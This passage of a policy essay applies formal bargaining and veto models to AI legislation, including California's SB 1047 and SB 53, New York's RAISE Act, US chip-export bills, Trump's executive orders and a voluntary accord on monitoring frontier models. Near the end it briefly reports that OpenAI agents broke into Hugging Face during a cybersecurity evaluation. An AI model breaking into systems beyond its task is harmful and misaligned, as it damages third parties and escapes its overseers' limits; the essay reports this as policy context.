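Agenda control can explain the revision, although Trahan may have had other reasons. Under a Republican House, she needed Obernolte to get a bill past Republican chairs and leaders, and she had to accept national uniformity as part of the deal. The November elections gave Democrats those positions from January 2027. Preemption had divided Democrats, so their leaders would have a reason to keep a preemptive bill off the floor. Trahan therefore needs Obernolte less to get the bill to the floor, but it still needs Republican votes in the Senate.

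### Chip controls in the 2027 defense bill

Attachment may still succeed for another kind of AI measure, bills on chip exports. In July 2026 senators planned to add three of these to the Senate defense bill through a manager's amendment, a set of changes that the people steering a bill offer together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with bipartisan support, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

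| Bill | Main effect, as Faisal describes it |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to match US rules |

The House passed its own defense bill that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House bill also carries the SAVE America Act, a divisive measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). The vote may have been close partly because that attachment lost the bill some support.

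In August, three right-leaning groups pressed House leaders to accept the chip measures (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In mid-October, the two chambers still had not agreed. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a text that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

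On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supported including the chip bills in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. By then, negotiators had softened the MATCH Act to let companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission. As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the full defense package within days, but Congress had not passed it.

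When everyone waits for a committee chair's approval, Shepsle and Weingast's account fits better than a theory of early gatekeeping. Scott's veto was also about to lose its value, because Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills and would normally become chair in January. If Scott had blocked them, she could have taken them up a few weeks later. Whether this influenced him is unknown.

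Unlike preemption in 2025, the chip bills had support from both parties and from the committees responsible for them, so attaching them to a must-pass bill mainly saves them from waiting for floor time. Preemption's supporters needed attachment to win votes they could not get otherwise, which is much harder when opponents can demand a separate vote or wait for a clean bill.

### Which committee should control AI bills

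The chip bills needed the Senate Banking Committee's approval because it handles export controls, while the Commerce Committee has led on frontier AI. Senators also disagree about whether to create a separate committee for AI. In Denzau and Mackay's model, such a committee would matter only if its members wanted different laws than the members who control AI bills now. A new committee that shared the preferences of the chamber's median member would release any bill that moved the law towards the median.

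Adding a committee without taking power from the old one could make gridlock worse. Suppose the chamber's median is at 50, one committee is at 20 and another is at 70. The first blocks changes to laws between 0 and 50, and the second blocks changes to laws between 50 and 90. If a bill needs both committees' approval, only laws stricter than 90 can change. Senators who want faster action on AI would need to give the new committee sole control of the subject, and the chairs who would lose that control have good reason to resist.

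## Bargaining with an executive who can veto or act alone

A bill that gets past committees and party leaders still needs a president's or governor's signature, unless legislators can override a veto. Executives can also act without the legislature, by giving orders to agencies or striking deals with companies. Legislators in California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws under the threat of a veto, while President Trump has relied on orders and voluntary agreements.

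### What a veto tells legislators

In the agenda-setter model, the Proposer knows what the approver will accept, so vetoes never happen. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) explains vetoes by assuming that legislators are unsure what the executive wants. They take a veto as a sign that the executive is harder to satisfy than they had hoped, so they concede more in their next bill. This gives the executive a reason to veto even an acceptable bill.

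In this invented example, no law is represented by 0, and legislators want a law at 80. An accommodating governor's ideal point is 40, and she prefers any law below 80 to no law. A tough governor's ideal point is 20, and she will sign nothing above 40. Legislators think there is a 40% chance that the governor is tough. They can pass one bill now and, if she vetoes it, one more, with δ = 0.5.

1. If only a tough governor would veto the first bill, legislators will respond to a veto with a bill at 40.
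2. An accommodating governor can therefore get her ideal law by vetoing the first bill. That law would leave her 40 points better off than no law, which is worth 20 now.
3. She signs the first bill only if it leaves her at least 20 points better off, so it can be no stricter than 60.

| First bill | Accommodating governor | Tough governor | Average value to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Signs | Signs | 40 |
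| 60 | Signs | Vetoes, then signs a bill at 40 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 44 |
| 80 | Often vetoes, to seem tough | Vetoes | 32 at most |

Legislators propose 60 first, then 40 if the governor vetoes it. If they had only one chance, they would propose 80, which would be worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 on average. The second chance lowers their average by 4 points, to 44, because it lets an accommodating governor hold out for a better bill.

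Cameron tested the theory on presidential vetoes from 1945 to 1992. Presidents vetoed few bills, but they vetoed important ones much more often when the other party controlled Congress. When Congress passed a new version of a vetoed bill, it usually made concessions. Welfare reform later followed this pattern. President Clinton vetoed two Republican versions and signed a third in 1996, after Congress dropped an overhaul of Medicaid and added money for child care.

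The evidence has a selection problem, because Congress abandons many vetoed bills and may revive mainly those on which concessions are easy. The veto also may not have caused the concessions. Congress could have made them because public opinion changed or an election was approaching.

### Persuading the governor, and losing her trust

Cameron's executive knows what she wants, but a governor may not know how strict an AI law should be, and legislators can try to influence her view. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden 2023) models a Proposer who can commission a study of the veto holder's best policy but cannot hide its result. If the veto holder's losses grow with the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal point, and the fallback policy is at 0, she accepts any bill up to twice her expected ideal point.

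Suppose the Proposer wants 100, and the governor's true ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 100. A negative number means she would want weaker rules than the fallback if she had all the facts. Her average ideal point is 25, so without a study she will sign a bill at 50. Kim and colleagues' method implies that the Proposer does best with a study that reveals only whether her ideal point is above −33. If it is, which happens eight times in nine, the average rises to 33 and she will sign a bill at 67. Otherwise, she vetoes the bill.

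More information would hurt the Proposer, because if the governor learned her own exact ideal point, she would sign the bill at 67 only 44% of the time. The best study for the Proposer therefore rules out only the cases in which the governor would most regret signing.

A governor may also be suspicious of why legislators chose a particular text. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), Ali, Mihm and Siga study a proposer who privately knows which policies are workable and an approver who may be unable to judge the policy proposed. In their example, a policy with value x gives the proposer x and the approver 2 − x. Values average 1, so a randomly chosen policy would benefit both.

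If the approver can never judge proposals, the Proposer always picks the policy with the highest x. With three workable policies, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, and the approver still gains by accepting. A fourth workable policy raises the average to 2.08, and she rejects every proposal.

Proposals that would help both sides can also be rejected. With eight workable policies and a one-in-four chance that the approver can judge the proposal, the Proposer offers something good for both sides in 84% of cases. An approver who cannot judge it accepts only about 17% of the time, so 34% of proposals pass. If the Proposer could promise to offer only policies that help both, his average gain would rise from 0.58 to 1.47 and hers from 0.1 to 0.53. He would do better even by letting chance choose the policy. Both sides can also gain when the approver is more likely to understand the proposal,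 so the Proposer has a reason to involve her, or experts she trusts, in drafting it.

This kind of distrust is plausible with AI bills, because few governors can tell whether a computing threshold or a test for dangerous capabilities is workable.

### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators had not overridden a governor's veto for more than four decades, so they needed a bill he would sign. He signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto.

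| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but the law bans no release |
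| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No required audit, but developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first harmful violation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation of the law's own duties |

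The legislature gave way on most of the demanding provisions and Newsom signed, as Cameron's model predicts. But the concessions do not match the reasons Newsom gave for his veto. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test that exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. Either legislators believed that his real objection was to the burden on companies, or he changed his mind about smaller models.

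The path to the final text was also more complicated than in Cameron's model, where legislators learn what the executive might accept only from vetoes. Wiener's early version of SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the safety and transparency duties in July 2025, after a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed at the time of his veto published its report. The report recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party checks. The bill therefore became stricter once legislators had better information about what the governor might accept.

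The report fits the cherry-picking model better. Newsom could compare the new bill with advice from people he had chosen, so he had less reason to fear a hidden flaw. The report fits Kim and colleagues' model less well because the veto holder, not the Proposer, commissioned it.

Lobbying also explains some of the changes. Technology companies, investors and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed SB 1047, and Wiener had weakened it in August 2024, before the veto. Anthropic, which had asked for changes to that bill, endorsed SB 53. A draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The experts had favoured outside verification, so pressure from companies or the governor's office explains the removal better than new evidence does. Public records do not show which source of pressure mattered more.

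### New York's negotiated signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. New York governors often agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. Hochul used this practice to bring the text much closer to California's AI law.

The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also replaced a threshold based on training costs with the $500 million revenue test. The deal added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and legislators kept a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

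As in the EU talks, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the final offer. If the governor prefers 20, legislators prefer 80 and the fallback is 0, the law lands at 40 when the legislature makes the final offer and at 20 when the governor does. According to press reports, an early proposal from Hochul's office would have replaced most of the bill with California's wording. The final law was stricter than that, so she did not set the terms alone.

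California's law may also have weakened the legislators' position, because the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks whatever New York did. If that moved New York's fallback from 0 to 10, a governor whose ideal point was 20 would sign nothing above 30, whereas before she would have signed anything up to 40. This could explain a weaker law even if legislators had known Hochul's views all along.

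The deal also depended on trust. Once Hochul had signed, legislators could have left the stricter act in place, and would have if they had cared only about this bill. But they need her signature on hundreds of other bills every year. Models with stationary strategies leave out this reason to keep a promise.

### How an order changes the fallback law

William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) analyses presidents who change policy without a vote. In his model, the president moves first, and Congress and the courts then decide whether to reverse him. An order succeeds if its opponents lack the votes to pass a new law and judges let it stand.

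In the invented Senate used to explain pivotal politics, the president was at 10, the veto pivot at 34 and the filibuster pivot at 60, and Congress could not change a law at 45. Suppose the president can change it by order. An order at 10 would backfire, because the senator at 34 would prefer a law at 50 and would cast the last vote needed to override his veto. His best choice is an order at 34, because that senator would prefer it to anything stricter. The order moves policy 11 points toward his position, and Congress cannot undo it.

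Howell found that presidents issued more major orders when majority parties in Congress were small or internally divided, and fewer when the other party controlled Congress. Both patterns fit the model, although the number of orders doesn't measure how far each one moved policy. Presidents also need some legal authority to issue an order, and their successors can revoke it.

### The order against state AI laws

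On 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify burdensome state laws and set conditions under which states with such laws would lose some broadband money.
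- The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission had to take steps towards federal rules or policies that could override state ones.
- White House advisers had to recommend a federal law with preemption.

The order binds those agencies, but it does not repeal any state law or excuse a developer from obeying one. California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. The White House also proposed a legislative framework that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Congress has not enacted the framework.

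### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has dealt with frontier developers mostly through agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

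On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Developers monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack other systems.
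2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it says that codifying the measures might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed the same day requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

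Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

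The force's leaders have used stronger language than the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". One of them, Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, breaches and other incidents. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

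On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". According to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to create independent committees and standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

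| Measure | Who has to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Order of December 2025 | Federal agencies | Binds the agencies, but not states or developers |
| Accord of September 2026 | Six companies | None of its own |
| Order on terminology, September 2026 | Federal agencies | Binds the agencies |
| Deadlines of December 2026 | The same six companies | None of their own |

A company that ignores the accord could still face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it might sue a company that publicly and falsely claims to have completed an audit. Officials can also apply pressure through the government's purchases of AI services and its controls on chip exports. These measures are less predictable than a statutory duty with a fixed penalty, and the next administration could drop them.

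### Do these steps make a federal law more likely?

Executive action, like new state laws, can move the fallback and so change how strict a bill the pivots will accept. In the invented numbers for the frontier AI bills, the fallback was at 10, the fourth most favourable Republican senator at 30 and the 31st House Republican at 20. Suppose a successful campaign against state laws would lower the fallback to 4 and a fully effective accord would raise it to 16.

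| | Fallback | Strictest bill that gets past a filibuster, if the president signs | Strictest bill that survives a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order removes state laws | 4 | 56 | 36 |
| No executive action | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Companies keep the accord | 16 | 44 | 24 |

Trump's attack on state laws should therefore make a strict federal law easier to pass, while the accord should make one harder to pass. Both effects depend on whether legislators expect the attack and the accord to last. If they think there is an even chance that the accord collapses, the expected fallback is 13 and the filibuster limit is 47, so an accord they doubt will last only slightly reduces support for a bill.

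The Senate's frontier AI talks were at a standstill by the day the companies signed the accord, but disputes among the senators had reappeared more than two weeks earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that voluntary promises took the place of a law. The administration said openly that it preferred cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing. That preference is probably a bigger obstacle to a law than the accord is, because it makes a veto more likely.

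The calculation leaves out one way the accord could help a law. Companies that already pay for auditors and board committees would lose less from a statute requiring them, and might want competitors to bear the same costs. Legislators could also write the accord's four layers into a bill and ask the president to sign what he had already endorsed. If companies miss the deadlines, members of Congress who had trusted the accord would have reason to lower their estimate of the fallback. The model therefore yields no single prediction, but an accord that companies visibly keep should reduce demand for anything much stricter than its terms.

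Secrecy makes it harder to codify the administration's AI testing framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), campaign groups argued that Congress needed full access to the framework while it worked on rules for frontier AI. The cherry-picking model supports this argument. Legislators who cannot see how the tests work may reject a bill based on good tests, because they cannot tell whether officials and companies chose the tests to protect the public or themselves.

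## Why agreement comes late and how long it lasts

In the basic closed-rule model, the first proposal always passes, because the Proposer knows what her colleagues will accept and waiting only shrinks the benefit. The AI Act, by contrast, took 37 months from the Commission's proposal to the governments' final approval. Open rules can cause delay because members amend each other's proposals, but theorists have also found causes of delay unrelated to amendments.

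### Uncertainty about what others will accept

Cramton's *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining* studies a buyer and a seller who each have private information about their preferences and lose something by waiting. Private information and losses from delay can also hold up a law. A government that could accept strict rules can gain by seeming unwilling to, like the accommodating governor in Cameron's veto model. Because the government also loses something by waiting, its willingness to wait is better evidence of what it would accept than its statements are.

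Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a flexible government would gain 6 from a lenient law and 3 from a strict one, while a tough government would gain 4 from the lenient law and lose 1 from the strict one. The Parliament will offer the lenient law only if it believes the government is tough. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per month, a flexible government that held out for six months to get the lenient law would gain 6 × 0.9⁶ = 3.19, which is more than the 3 it would get by accepting the strict law now. Holding out for seven months would bring only 2.87, so a flexible government would rather accept the strict law immediately. Seven months of deadlock would therefore convince the Parliament that the government is tough. If δ were 0.8, four months would be enough.

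Delay of this kind should be longest when bluffing brings large gains and negotiators have no easier way to learn each other's limits. In the EU, negotiators sometimes misjudge even their own side. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, a report on the 2019–2024 term, describes a "worrying number" of trilogue deals that ran into trouble in the Council. Negotiators agreed on a law on platform workers in December 2023, but it failed to get a qualified majority, and they needed a new deal in February 2024. Governments also rejected provisional deals on social security coordination in 2019 and 2021, and that 2016 proposal was still unfinished in 2024.

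### Waiting for the other side to give in

Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, ask why countries let ruinous budget deficits continue when everyone agrees that they must end. In their model, two groups both want the deficit closed, but whichever gives in first pays more than half of the new taxes. Each group knows how much the crisis hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. As time passes without a concession, each learns that its rival is not among the types that suffer most. A group gives in when

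chance that the rival gives in this month × gain if it does = cost of waiting another month.

If a group loses 2 for each month it waits and would gain 12 if its rival gave in, it holds out as long as it thinks the chance of the rival giving in each month is more than one in six.

The model implies that agreement comes sooner when deadlock is more painful, and later when the burden falls more unequally. If the groups shared the burden equally, they would agree at once. They would also do so if each group knew how much deadlock hurt the others, because the group that suffered more would see no point in waiting. The final deal can look much like one rejected earlier, because nothing has changed except that time has passed. France's successful stabilisation in 1926 closely resembled a failed programme from 1924.

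The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models followed a similar path. France and Germany turned against the Spanish presidency's two-tier proposal in November 2023, yet the deal reached a month later still had two tiers. But the standoff lasted only weeks, and the failure of France, Germany and Italy to win over a fourth government explains its end at least as well.

The dispute in Congress over preempting state AI laws looks like a war of attrition. Companies bear the cost of complying with different state laws, while safety campaigners fear an accident before Congress acts, and each side can hope that the other will give in first. In the model, however, both sides would rather concede than stay deadlocked forever. A senator who is content with no federal law would rather stay deadlocked, as would a campaigner who prefers California's law to a weak federal one. If there are enough such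 people on either side, the deadlock will last.

### Waiting until agreement is worth more

The benefit from a law can also grow. *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995) lets the total benefit change at random while the players bargain, and requires unanimous agreement. *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (Merlo and Wilson, 1997) shows that when players share a discount factor and can divide the benefit freely, any delay in the stationary equilibrium is efficient. The players wait only if the total benefit they expect later, after discounting, is larger than the one available now.

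Eraslan and Merlo found in *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* that majority rule can instead produce agreement "too soon". A simplified two-round example with invented numbers shows why. Three lawmakers can divide 75 today or wait a year, when the total will be 60 or 160 with equal probability. Next year is their last chance, so whoever is the Proposer then will keep everything. Each lawmaker has a one-in-three chance of being the Proposer and so expects about 36.7, which is worth 33 today if δ = 0.9.

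Under unanimity, a deal today would have to give each of the three lawmakers at least 33, or 99 in total. Only 75 is available, so they wait. Under majority rule, today's Proposer can give one colleague 33 and keep 42. Both prefer this to waiting, but the third lawmaker gets nothing and the group as a whole loses 24. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) tested the theory in a laboratory in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*. Majority rule was less efficient than unanimity where the theory predicted it would be, although behaviour under majority rule was often far from the exact predictions.

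A law on frontier AI might be worth more next year if technical standards or better tests for dangerous capabilities are on the way. Even its supporters could then have a reason to wait, and a body with a high voting threshold, such as the Council, can be expected to wait more often than one that decides by simple majority. But the model includes only the benefits to the negotiators, so a delay that is efficient for them can be harmful overall if the public bears the risk in the meantime.

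### Elections that may change the Proposer

*Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) attributes delay to optimism about future bargaining power, defined as the chance of being the Proposer. Suppose two parties are dividing a dollar before an election that will fix this chance, and each expects to hold three quarters of the power afterward. If a dollar after the election is worth more than 67 cents now, each party believes that waiting will bring it more than 50 cents, so no division today can satisfy both. The delay depends on the winner keeping its advantage for some time, because winning power that could shift again the next day would bring little.

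In Ortner's *A theory of political gridlock* (2017), gridlock can arise even when parties are not optimistic. A compromise changes the parties' popularity, and they cannot divide in advance the prize that the election winner gets. Gridlock occurs when the policy a party wants would lose it votes, the prize is large and the race is close. This happens only if voters notice the issue, whereas optimism can also block an obscure bill.

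Between 1947 and 1990, Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after, according to a count by David Mayhew that Simsek and Yildiz cite. Both theories fit that pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that new presidents arrive with a programme ready to pass.

The Senate's frontier AI talks stalled about five weeks before the 2026 midterms. If Republicans had expected to lose as many seats as they did, they should have wanted a deal while they still held the majority, so the optimism theory explains the stall only if they expected to do better. Tim Scott's support for the chip bills in December fits the theory better, because the election result was known by then and a Democrat was about to replace him as committee chair.

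Simsek and Yildiz also predict longer delay before a presidential election than before midterms, and longer delay when the president cannot run again. Both conditions hold for 2028, which makes 2027 a more promising year than 2028 for a federal AI law. Their data also show longer delay when the president cannot run again, but the sample is too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

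### Deadlines and how long EU laws take

Optimistic negotiators also tend to wait until just before a deadline to agree, because by then too little time is left for their position to improve. In 2011 party leaders in Congress agreed to raise the debt ceiling on 31 July and passed the law on 2 August, a day before the government would have defaulted. The effect is weaker when the exact deadline is uncertain.

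EU laws passed at first reading in the 2019–2024 term took 17 months on average, compared with 39 months for those that needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). Excluding urgent crisis laws, the European Parliament puts the first-reading average at 20 months, so the AI Act took nearly twice as long as an ordinary first-reading law. The 2026 law that delayed parts of it took just over seven months, with the August deadline approaching. All these averages leave out proposals that never passed or are still stuck, so they understate how long a new proposal is likely to take.

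The number of trilogues shows the rush before the European elections of June 2024.

| Period | Trilogues | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 | 75 | 13 |
| 2020 | 173 | 14 |
| 2021 | 129 | 11 |
| 2022 | 175 | 15 |
| 2023 | 333 | 28 |
| January to 9 April 2024 | 88 | 27 |

Part of the increase would have happened without an election, since a new Commission needs time to draft proposals and the chambers need time to adopt positions. The pandemic also disrupted the early years. But negotiators on the migration and asylum package explicitly planned around the vote, with a timetable shared by five successive Council presidencies. They reached agreement in December 2023, in a trilogue that lasted several days.

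The AI Act's negotiators also faced an election deadline. During the final trilogue, IAPP (2023) reported that failure to reach a deal would probably delay the law by at least a year, until after the elections. Talks would then have restarted with a new Commission, a different Parliament and Hungary holding the Council presidency. Still, an EU election is a softer deadline than the end of a US Congress, when every unfinished bill lapses. The Parliament elected in 2019 inherited 44 proposals on which its predecessor had taken no position, and it continued work on 34 of them.

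### When a law becomes the next fallback

Most of the models so far end when a law passes. Real laws usually stay in force until someone changes them, so the law that legislators adopt today is the fallback in their next negotiation. David Baron began the formal study of this problem in 1996 with a model in which a legislature returns to the same programme every session. In his model, majority rule moves the policy towards the median member's ideal point over time.

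The result is harsher when members divide a benefit repeatedly. In a three-member model that Kalandrakis published in 2004, each year's division is the next year's fallback, and eventually every proposer takes the whole benefit. A member who received nothing last year would receive nothing again if the proposal failed, so she will vote for a proposal that gives her almost nothing.

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models two players whose preferences vary over time as circumstances change, and who must both agree to replace the policy in force. A player may vote against a policy she likes today because she expects to dislike it later and knows the other player will refuse to undo it.

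The following two-year example, again with invented numbers, applies this to a licensing rule for AI models. Legislators A and B can each block any change, and there is no rule now. This year the rule would be worth 2 to A and 5 to B. Next year there is an even chance that nothing will have changed. Otherwise the technology will have made the rule a burden, costing A 6, though B will still gain 1 from it and refuse to repeal it. With δ = 0.9, their total expected gains are:

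| Choice this year | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| No rule, and a new decision next year | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Rule that expires after one year | 2.9 | 7.25 |

A rejects the permanent rule even though she wants the rule this year and would prefer a permanent rule to none. By waiting, she can still say no if circumstances change. B can see that A likes the rule but cannot credibly promise to give it up later.

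These fears reinforce themselves, because if each player expects the other to defend the existing policy, disagreements will last longer, and so the choice of policy matters more. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, both players prefer the same policy on average. They want different policies 34% of the time but vote for different ones 77% of the time. The 2016 version of *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* proves that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

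A single decisive legislator doesn't have to worry about being stuck with a law, because she can reverse it whenever she likes. The worry grows as more actors gain a veto. By this reasoning, the two chambers, the filibuster and the president's veto make members of Congress cautious about AI rules they might otherwise support, because those same hurdles would make the rules hard to repeal.

### Expiry dates and review clauses

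An expiry date, or sunset clause, solves A's problem in the example by restoring the old fallback after a year. B gets a little less than under a permanent rule, but far more than if A blocked it. Dziuda and Loeper therefore favour sunset clauses when changes in circumstances are temporary and do not recur. When the same changes keep coming back, as with recessions, they suggest tying the fallback to a measure of conditions, as many countries do when they index benefits to inflation.

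A review clause offers A less because it obliges someone to reconsider the law but leaves it in force unless B agrees to change it. In the example, A accepts a rule with a review clause if she thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that the review would persuade B to drop a rule that had become a burden. She would therefore reject the rule if B could safely ignore the review.

Expiry also has drawbacks. When a law is about to lapse, whoever would mind losing it least can demand concessions for renewing it, and an unrelated dispute could end the safety duties. Companies may also put off spending on compliance if they expect the duties to end. Dziuda and Loeper find cases in which a law that continues by default does better than a fixed fallback, mainly where conditions change slowly, though the advantage in their example is small.

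### Fixed rules and changing AI models

AI developers can change what a law does without anyone amending it. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models as developers use more computing power. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of those models will fall below the threshold. The stricter duties can therefore apply to more companies while protecting the public less.

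In Krehbiel's model, legislators may be unable to correct such drift. The invented Senate with a president at 10 could not change any law between 34 and 60. If it had passed a law at 50 and new technology reduced the law's effect to 40, a majority might want to restore it, but the veto pivot at 34 would oppose the change. Congress could act only once the law's effect fell below 34.

The AI Act shows how much can change while legislators work. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, and these took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

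The SAFE AI Act would bring most of its measures into force 18 months after enactment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its test tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the trend holds, time horizons would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A model that can now handle 27-hour tasks would be succeeded by one that handles tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The trend may slow, and a longer time horizon does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor. But legislators voting on the bill would be making rules for models very different from those they can test.

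That is a reason to keep technical details out of the statute. The SAFE AI Act does this by having the government set the safety standards, and the AI Act lets the Commission update its computing threshold. In the licensing example, an agency that reliably suspended the rule once it became a burden would give A and B the same gains as an expiry date, without the risk that a renewal vote fails. Dziuda and Loeper did not model an agency, so this point extrapolates from their work. Their model also assumes that conditions vary within a stable pattern, but AI capabilities have been rising steadily, so a formula written today could also go out of date.

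Delegation moves the dispute to who controls the agency. If A thinks the agency will side with B, she is no better off than under a permanent rule. In the United States, because the president has influence over the Commerce Department, a legislator who trusts the agency today may distrust it after the next election. Legislators can limit the risk by fixing a range within which the agency may move a threshold, or by keeping a veto, as the Parliament and the Council do over the Commission's delegated acts. A veto brings back some of the original problem, because using it leaves the outdated threshold in place.

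### Whether incidents speed up laws

In Alesina and Drazen's model, an incident that makes deadlock worse for everyone should bring agreement sooner. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, however, legislators who expect the alarm to fade may refuse a law that would outlast it. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, compared economic stabilisations across many countries and found that they were more likely in a crisis. They were also more likely at the start of a government's term, when one party held a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints.

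In the summer of 2026, the United States had something like a crisis but few of the other conditions for agreement. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and warnings from the industry followed. By mid-September, Roll Call reported, lawmakers had quickly expressed concern, but several Republican senators said their party's weekly policy lunch had not discussed AI regulation in depth. The Speaker rejected a moratorium on AI development because he thought the country would lose its lead over China. For leaders who held that view, the incident had not made waiting worse than acting.

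The summer's events may have affected the proposals more than the laws. Between July and November, Trahan's FRONTIER Act gained a provision letting the government block dangerous models, although the Democrats' election victory could also explain this change. The White House reached its voluntary accord with six companies by the end of September, which is consistent with the finding that less constrained executives move faster.

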